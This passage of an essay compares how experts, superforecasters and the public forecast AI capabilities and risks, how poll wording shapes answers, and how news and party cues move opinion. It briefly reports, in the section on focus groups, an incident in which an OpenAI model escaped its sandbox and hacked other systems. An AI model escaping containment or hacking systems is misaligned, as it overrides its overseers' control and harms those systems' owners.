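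If the date was 2026, the superforecasters' median was two years late, the experts' was four years late and the public's was eleven years late. The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Mythos exceeded the public's median before the survey closed.

Naam mainly argues that tests like METR's make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work. He compares the 26.7 hours with data from inside AI companies, where the equivalent horizon on real tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The panel was asked about METR's tasks, so his comparison does not make its forecasts any more accurate. But on Naam's evidence, someone who doubted that AI could reliably do a day of messy office work by now was closer to the truth than the eleven-year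 error suggests.

In mathematics, the public did about as badly as the experts. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems when the panel was asked about them in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public's forecasts were largely similar. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was found with AI in November 2026. If that proof counts, the experts' forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2030.

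Some forecasters defended low numbers by noting that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize. They took this to rule out the earlier dates almost entirely. If the panel required an award, 10% for 2027 would turn out to be a good forecast because of the prize rules, not because AI was weak at mathematics. Others had argued that current AI lacked the conceptual creativity to solve such a problem, and the proof is direct evidence against that argument.

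Experts have also underestimated AI progress in programming. In late 2025 their median forecast was that the best AI system would solve 33% of the problems in a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure soon after the survey closed.

Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI more than the public has. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Nobody can score these answers yet, but AI repeatedly outpaced forecasts between the two surveys, and the public seems to have learned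 less from that.

### More worry but fewer expected disasters

The public predicts fewer AI disasters than experts and superforecasters do, even though it was the least positive of the three groups in the spring survey about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

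| Forecast or opinion | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of such an event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI's overall effect to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

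The difference between worry and forecasts may come partly from comparing this panel with opinion polls of other people. Experts were about as positive in Pew's 2024 survey as in the panel, but only 17% of Pew's public expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 42% of the panel's. So the panel's public seems much more favourable to AI than Americans in general, and a representative sample might also give a different probability of disaster. But the pattern also appears within the panel, where the public expects fewer disasters than the experts do and is still less positive overall.

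The most likely explanation is that the public expects AI to be less powerful. Weaker AI would bring smaller benefits and would also be less likely to crash a power grid. The forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and both are more plausible if people trust AI with important work or if AI is good at hacking. The experts' forecasts of larger catastrophes depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. If AI progress was slow up to 2030, they gave a 1% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The chance rose to 5% if progress was rapid. By 2100 the figures were 2% and 10%.

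A person who expects little benefit from a technology will accept less risk from it, so she may want to stop it even if she thinks it is fairly safe. A superforecaster may think a disaster that kills 50 people is more likely than not and still welcome AI because she expects it to save far more lives.

The public may also be thinking of slower harms, such as a gradual loss of friendships or of the ability to think for oneself, which would not count as a disaster in the panel's question. Two thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but so did a similar share of experts, so this worry cannot explain why the public is gloomier. Decision-making is a more plausible explanation, because 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, while the public was split (37% expected people to get better and 39% expected them to get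 worse).

Some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity with probabilities. Someone who pictures a single dramatic event may overlook that an accident has many chances to happen over 25 years, and that $100 billion in damage is not enormous for the world economy. People can also give very different answers when asked for odds instead of a percentage.

If the public does underestimate AI's power, learning more about it might not make people calmer, because they could come to expect both more benefits and more disasters. Superforecasters expected the most disasters and were also the most positive about AI's overall effect.

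### Similar economic forecasts, different policies

On the economy, the public's forecasts are much closer to those of specialists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public in the United States. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, annual economic growth of 2.5%, and a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. Official and private forecasts of growth were typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Respondents' forecasts varied more within groups than between them.

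Pew found that the public was much more likely than experts to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, but someone who expects a slight decline and someone who expects mass unemployment would give the same answer to its question. When researchers asked for numbers, the typical member of the public did not predict an economic collapse.

The experts forecast bigger changes in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They expected growth of around 4% a year, and they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

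The groups differed much more in their policy preferences than in their forecasts. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a guaranteed job for everyone. The public supported all three measures. Since the groups made similar economic forecasts, different estimates of AI's effects are unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed on policy.

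Values are one possible reason. The public may care more about security of income, or may be less willing to risk a small chance of ruin for a richer country. But people can also disagree about the factual question of whether a policy works. An economist may oppose a job guarantee because she thinks it would waste money, while someone else supports it because he thinks it would keep people in useful work. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how six policies would affect growth and labour force participation. The public could therefore support a job guarantee because it is mistaken about the policy's effects, even if its forecast for the economy is sound.

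### Pooling the public's forecasts with the experts'

The tournament's forecasts became more accurate when the institute pooled them, but pooling the expert panel's forecast about eight-hour tasks with the public's would have made it less accurate. If AI reached that level in 2026, the experts' forecast of 2030 was four years late and the public's forecast of 2037 was 11 years late, so their average was more than seven years late. With these errors, the formula for the best weight gives the public a negative weight, which in practice means leaving its forecast out. Adding the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 to the experts' would have helped, because it was also late but only by two years.

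A pooled forecast would have depended heavily on how it weighted people. In the wave that asked about the Millennium Prize, the panel had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. If a similar mix of people had answered the question about eight-hour tasks and each person had counted equally, the public would have made up three quarters of the pool and largely determined its median. Averaging the three groups' medians would have given about 2032, still later than the experts' forecast.

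On the mathematics question, adding the public would have changed little, because its forecasts were already close to the experts'.

A public that expects slow change would be more useful on subjects where experts expect too much progress. The tournament's experts overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become, and people with lower expectations could have made their forecast more accurate. The scored forecasts about AI's abilities have mostly been too low, so on that subject the evidence supports the critics of wider participation, but not those who think the public exaggerates what AI can do.

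Underestimating what AI can do does not necessarily mean underestimating the harm it will cause, because companies might make powerful systems safe or governments might restrict them. Experts put the chance of a major harm event at 62% and the public put it at 35%, for an equally weighted average of 48.5%. That average is closer to the truth than the experts' figure only if the real chance is below about 55%.

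No question about an AI catastrophe has resolved, and the harm event may take decades to occur. If it happens by the end of 2050, the public's forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.42 and the experts' 0.14. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.12 and 0.38. Experts thought that if such an event occurred at all, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Given their 62% forecast, that implies a chance of roughly 31% by that date. A disaster in the next few years would therefore be evidence against the public's lower forecast, but ten years without one would be only weak evidence for it.

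## How far answers depend on the wording of the question

Many people apparently cannot put a number on what they believe about an event as unlikely as human extinction, though all these forecasts rely on their being able to. The most striking evidence comes from the survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

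The institute first asked 912 graduates to give the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the graduates seemed to see the risk much as better-informed people did.

The institute then went back to the same sample with a different question. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The two answers about AI differ by a factor of

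0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

A gap that large would reverse many decisions. In the earlier example, delaying advanced AI by a year saved more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. If the chance of extinction is 2%, removing a twenty-sixth of it is enough. If it is 1 in 30 million, even removing all of it falls short by a factor of about 23,000. Averaging the two answers doesn't help, because the decision then depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean, about 1%, could justify the delay, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 39,000, which is too low.

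Two things changed between the questions, and either could explain the drop. One is the number format. Someone who thinks of percentages as whole numbers has no option between 0% and 1%, whereas "1 in X" lets her give a number as small as she likes. The other is the addition of examples, which could have lowered answers through anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to move towards numbers she has just seen. Graduates who had read "1 in 10 million" may have taken it as a hint about the size of answer the researchers expected. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask one group for percentages after showing it the examples, and another for odds without examples.

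The examples probably did affect people's answers. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a further survey that left out the rarest examples, in which several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they had misjudged the risk or only meant that it was very low.

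Examples can also inform people. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so a lower number is not necessarily more accurate. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that the beliefs people report can be more concentrated than the known distribution, with too little probability on outlying results.

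Officials can be just as imprecise about small probabilities. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

### Whether experts would change their answers too

When Karger gave the interview, in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second question on experts or superforecasters. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on how to ask about low probabilities, using questions that let researchers check people's accuracy. Among the few hundred people who had taken part by then, some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others.

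AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, doubts that its respondents' estimates would drop as far as the graduates' did. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power is usually 5%. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that a researcher who believed 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny probability. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, even though they had had more time to compare the risk with other rare events.

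The rounding argument is strong for 5% but weaker for the graduates' 2%. The argument from long reflection is less convincing, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Together these points make a 600,000-fold drop among researchers hard to believe, but they do not rule out a tenfold drop in the median, from 5% to 0.5%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either the specialists or the superforecasters in the tournament. The participants held their views firmly, but someone can resist other people's arguments and still give a different number when the response format changes.

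### Tasks, occupations and the date of full automation

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts in autumn 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

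An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the forecast date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Earlier surveys also found a gap. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 researchers put the automation of all tasks in 2061 and of all occupations 122 years away, in about 2138.

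Some of the difference between the answers about tasks and those about occupations may come from something other than those two words. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Picturing a difficult job may make full automation seem further off. Some researchers may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when the machines would be feasible.

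A second change of wording had a smaller but still large effect. Grace and colleagues gave half the researchers fixed dates and asked for the probability of success by each, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked when each would be reached. On the question about tasks, researchers given dates put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace's team weighted them equally.

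Publicising one answer rather than another affects what everyone else believes. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that other writers have reported the forecast date for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. Pooling the two, with some other changes of method, gives a median date of 2073.

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk were steadier, at least across the wordings that Grace's team tried. The median was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with or without the phrase "within the next 100 years". It was 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than AI advances causing it in any way. Different people answered each version, so the group was inconsistent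 even though no individual contradicted themselves. None of these versions asked for odds or gave examples of rare events.

Wording can also mislead the people who analyse the answers. The first version of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its expert panel, treated predictions of how others would judge AI progress as probabilities of each scenario. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects only 70% of the judges to agree would answer 70%, even though she thinks the probability of moderate progress is 100%. The institute revised the report after critics explained the mistake.

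### Five surveys with the same result

The public's general attitude to AI depends much less on wording. In the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys from 2026 in which Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos asked about AI in different ways. The surveys had between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents, and in each, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

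The lead of negative over positive views of AI varied a great deal between polls. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, or equally both, and found 52% more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% in the middle. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and found 55% for harm and 34% for good. The negative shares are almost the same, but Pew's positive share is about a quarter of Quinnipiac's. Many people who choose a middle option would probably give the positive answer if they had to pick a side, although the questions also differ because Pew's is about feelings and Quinnipiac's is about a prediction. Pew's ratio of more than five to one therefore makes the public look more one-sided than Quinnipiac's of about 1.6 to one.

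A few years ago, polls disagreed even on whether more people expected good or harm from AI. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 48% of US adults expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm. About two months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found that only 9% expected more good, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of something frightening. The agreement among Roser's five surveys suggests that opinion has since become more settled and more negative.

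Questions about AI products still get more favorable answers than questions about AI in general. In 2025, Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes an attempt to find out why. In October 2025, its researchers put the same statement to 500 US adults, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking of when they answered.

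| What people considered | Agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals (64%) | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society (36%) | 31% | 39% |

Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work but worries about what AI will do to elections can honestly give a favourable or an unfavourable answer. However, respondents explained their answers only after giving them, so those who already disliked AI may have cited social harms to justify their view. The result fits the earlier finding that Americans think AI poses more risk to society than to themselves. It also means that a company could commission a favourable poll, and a campaign group an unfavourable one, without asking dishonest questions.

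Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" can refer to how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or how anxious a person feels. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But when Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% answered only a little or not at all. Answers about concern are therefore a poor measure of how much AI risk is on people's minds.

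### Support for a pause, and people with no opinion

Some people who answer a poll have no opinion until the pollster asks for one. Researchers call their answers non-attitudes or pseudo-opinions. If such people answer at random, they make the public look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose 30% of people have no view on a policy and the rest favour it by 60 to 40, so that 42% of the whole sample is in favour and 28% is against. Random answers from the 30% would change the result to 57% in favour and 43% against. But if those people follow a cue in the question, measured support could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

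Polls about pausing AI give some idea of how much cues in a question matter. In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a pause on certain kinds of AI research, YouGov found 58–61% of Americans in favour and 19–23% against, depending on the wording. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities told 2,444 people that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, to reduce demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

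The drop of seven to ten points suggests that a noticeable minority based their answers on the question's wording. However, one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% were still in favour, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. Even in the more neutral version, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one. If everyone who was neutral or unsure had sided with the opponents, the result would have been 51% to 49%.

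Support for regulation shows a similar pattern. In a Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022, 82% supported government regulation of AI. When Monmouth asked about a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs, 55% were in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. A majority wanted oversight in every poll, but its size varied by more than 20 points. Monmouth did not mention drawbacks, such as slower access to new medicines, so its poll cannot show how much people would give up for regulation.

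Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is called acquiescence. Researchers can detect it by showing opposite statements to random halves of a sample. If 60% of one half agree that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and 55% of the other half agree that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, then at least 15% of people would agree with both. Acquiescence may have raised the share of favourable answers in the Ipsos and Second Raven polls, which asked people to agree or disagree with a positive statement. It may also have affected scores on the quiz about AI's false statements, where people did better on average when the right answer was to agree. It cannot explain answers to a question that makes people choose between "more harm" and "more good".

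### Who answers the question

Bad samples can distort results as much as bad wording. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small payments. He cites an opt-in poll in which one in five American respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% gave that answer.

Careless answers distort poll results most when few people hold a view. If a tenth of a panel clicks at random on one of two options, a view that 3% of people hold will show up as 7.7%, more than twice the true figure, while a view that 60% hold will show up as 59%. An opt-in poll may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether most people want AI regulated, but a very poor guide to how many are certain that it will kill everyone.

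Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, an online platform, but removed those who failed attention checks and weighted the answers to match the US population. The Forecasting Research Institute also recruited its graduates through Prolific. These graduates may not represent the public well, but that does not explain the 600,000-fold gap between the two answers, because both came from the same sample.

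People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are even less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given 5% in answer to a similar question in 2023. The organisers of the Harvard event had added a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number, and their survey followed more than two years of further AI progress. They list self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference, but cannot tell from their data how much each reason contributed.

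### Which answers count as judgements

An answer is worth treating as a judgement if it leans the same way when researchers reword the question, offer a middle option or mention the opposing view. Americans' concern about AI in general and their wish for oversight now meet that standard, but the graduates' estimates of extinction risk fail it completely.

Comparisons between risks changed much less with the wording than the estimates themselves did. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median for extinction caused by AI was two fifths of their median for extinction from any cause, and when they answered in odds, it was half. People also respond sensibly to time limits. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. These people may have had a reasonable sense of which outcomes are more likely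 without knowing what probability to give any of them.

Estimates near the middle of the scale are probably also less sensitive to wording. The public's 35% estimate for a major AI harm event by 2050 is easy to express either as a percentage or as about one in three.

An institution could try to avoid the problem by leaving the estimates to specialists and asking citizens only how much risk they would accept. But according to Karger, people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. They may have the same difficulty when deciding how much risk to accept. They would need comparisons with familiar dangers, and the choice of comparisons could influence their answers.

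The graduates' answers are also of little use to critics of the public. The 2% estimate is about five times the superforecasters' and would suggest that the public exaggerates the danger, but the estimate of 1 in 30 million is more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' and would suggest that the public is complacent. Until researchers know which way of asking is more accurate, they cannot tell from these surveys whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk of extinction, so they cannot say whether adding its estimate to the experts' would help.

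## How opinion on AI moves with news, parties and persuasion

People who give the same answer when a question is reworded can still change their minds after a week of alarming headlines, a president's speech or an advertising campaign. If the public had real power over AI, companies and campaigners would have more reason to try to sway public opinion.

### Fear of extinction and voting priorities

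In early summer 2026, many Americans thought AI might end humanity, but few treated it as a pressing political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by the online magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

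These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. About one in 14 of those who expected extinction gave AI that priority, compared with about one in 18 other voters. Believing that AI would probably destroy humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked it.

Some of these voters may not have meant their answer about extinction very seriously. Others may believe in the danger but see little point in voting on it if the candidates don't offer different ways of reducing it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He notes that voters opposed automation bans for most industries but not for software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Gizmodo,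 a technology news site, describes polling in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more in importance than any other.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

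The two polls could differ this much even if nobody had changed their mind, because someone can see a moderate chance of extinction without thinking it likely. The difference therefore doesn't show that fear had more than doubled since The Argument's poll.

Other polls give a mixed picture of what changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a US poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in Britain. But the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in late September as Pew had found earlier in the year. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) even found that general opinion of AI had improved by early October, to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable,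 from 42% and 51% a month before.

These polls measured what people thought of AI but not how it ranked against the cost of living or health care, so they don't show whether the September warnings turned AI into an issue that decides votes.

### Whether alarm after a warning is bias or learning

Critics can attribute a rise in concern after alarming news to the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973). They proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most of their participants thought that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third. The opposite is true, but words that begin with K are easier to think of. Similarly, someone who has just read about a rogue AI system may raise her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe because she can now picture one,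 even if the article contained no new evidence.

Early in a 2023 YouGov survey, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. When the survey later named causes, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific event, such as extinction by nuclear weapons, more likely than a broader one that includes it. This probably happens because a named cause is easier to imagine.

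The availability heuristic can also make people too calm. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so a person who relied on memory alone would put the danger near zero. A frightening news story could bring her estimate closer to the truth, even if she reacted for a bad reason.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, explains how the availability heuristic can spread alarm through a society. A few people express fear of some danger. Others who know little about it treat that fear as information and repeat it, which makes the danger easier for everyone to recall. Some people join in to protect their reputations, because doubting a popular fear can make them look callous. Activists or companies who understand the process, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can start it deliberately. Millions of people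 may end up holding a belief that rests on very little evidence. Complacency can spread in the same way, if people dismiss a danger because everyone around them does.

Whether a rise in concern is a mistake depends on how much evidence the news contained. Suppose a person thinks there is a 5% chance that AI companies are heading for a disaster. She also thinks that an insider is three times as likely to resign in protest if they are as if they aren't. When she learns of such a resignation, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, tells her to multiply her odds by three:

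new odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 3 = 0.158

This is a probability of about 14%, so she is right to nearly triple her estimate. But if she reads two more articles about the same resignation and treats each as new evidence, she will triple the odds twice more and reach 59%. In a cascade, many people make this mistake at once.

How much a warning should change someone's estimate of AI risk also depends on why she thinks the speaker gave it. If she believes AI executives would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because it advertises the power of their products, their warnings should not change her estimate at all. In the Politico poll, 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt.

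The largest recorded jump in Americans' concern about AI has lasted. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. This suggests that people aren't reacting only to vivid news, because such concern should fade when the headlines do.

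Answers to another long-running question have moved more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. AI became much more capable throughout this period, so steady learning about its dangers would not explain the dip. But people may have been judging the harm and good AI had done so far, and in 2025 they may have found it more useful than they had expected.

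Adults under 30 have changed their minds most. McClain and Park found that 39% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024 and 55% in June 2026, while the figure for people aged 65 and over was 59% in both years. Over the same period, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Both increases came before the September warnings. Young adults may have been responding to their own job prospects, since news about AI was available to every age group, but they also get their news from different places.

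Focus groups in summer 2026 suggest that a real incident can persuade people whom warnings do not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions that tested messages about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and both groups now found catastrophic risks plausible.

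An actual escape is better evidence than an executive's opinion, so people learning from evidence would respond this way. But the story was also vivid, and participants compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, so the availability heuristic predicts the same result. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to the two versions at random.

Participants in the first round supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, exaggerated fears of extinction may harm public decisions about AI less than critics expect, because many people support regulation for other reasons.

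### Taking cues from parties

Few people have time to study AI risk, so many may follow politicians they trust. Republicans had a clear cue in September 2026, when President Trump played down concerns about AI and argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026).

Liberals have become more concerned that AI will end humanity, while conservatives' concern has hardly changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

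Opinion on other questions about AI has also shifted along party lines.

- Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Republicans had previously been the more worried party.
- Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February 2026 that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.
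- The Washington Times (2026) describes an Axios Harris poll in which the two parties viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024 but very differently two years later, when Democrats had become much more negative.
- In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

The timing suggests that politics was partly responsible. Republicans and Democrats saw the same technology develop, but a Republican administration that favoured rapid AI development took office in January 2025.

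People may have had reasons for this other than copying their leaders. The danger from AI depends partly on how well the government supervises companies. Democrats who expect Trump's officials to supervise them badly have a reason to raise their risk estimates, and Republicans who trust those officials have a reason to lower theirs. Both groups could be reasoning well from their opinions of the government, although at least one of those opinions must be wrong.

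Party loyalty also explains less than these gaps suggest. Clearer Thinking, which studies how people reason, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were evenly represented among the 17% of Americans who were almost certain that it could. In AP-NORC's poll, a majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although the president had been arguing for speed.

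Many voters have no party to follow on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. An AP-NORC poll later that month found the parties effectively tied, with 23% trusting Democrats more and 21% trusting Republicans more.

The parties differ more on what to do about the danger. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters but only 44% of Trump voters agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it might mean falling behind other countries, and that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. The split is partly a difference in risk tolerance and may also reflect different estimates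 of what China would do. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated its own companies, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

When voters do follow party leaders, a large electorate may contain very few separate judgements. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about an AI proposal. If they judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. Now suppose that 500 of them copy the leaders of one party, 300 copy the leaders of another, and only 201 judge independently. The two sets of leaders also judge independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The larger party's followers need one more vote to win and will almost always get it, so the other 501 voters have almost no effect on the result, and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

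The result is better if the parties are the same size. With 400 followers each, their votes cancel out whenever the leaders disagree, and the 201 independent voters decide. Overall, the majority is right 84% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes happen when both parties' leaders are wrong. Cue-taking raises the correlation between people's errors in the earlier formula for averages, and adding more people does not remove that correlation.

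American opinion on AI is not yet this partisan, since more than half of Republicans disagree with Trump about its pace. But if the two parties adopt firmer positions, even a poll of millions could measure little more than how many followers each party has.

### Persuasive chatbots

AI systems can themselves change people's political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 people in Britain, used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group.

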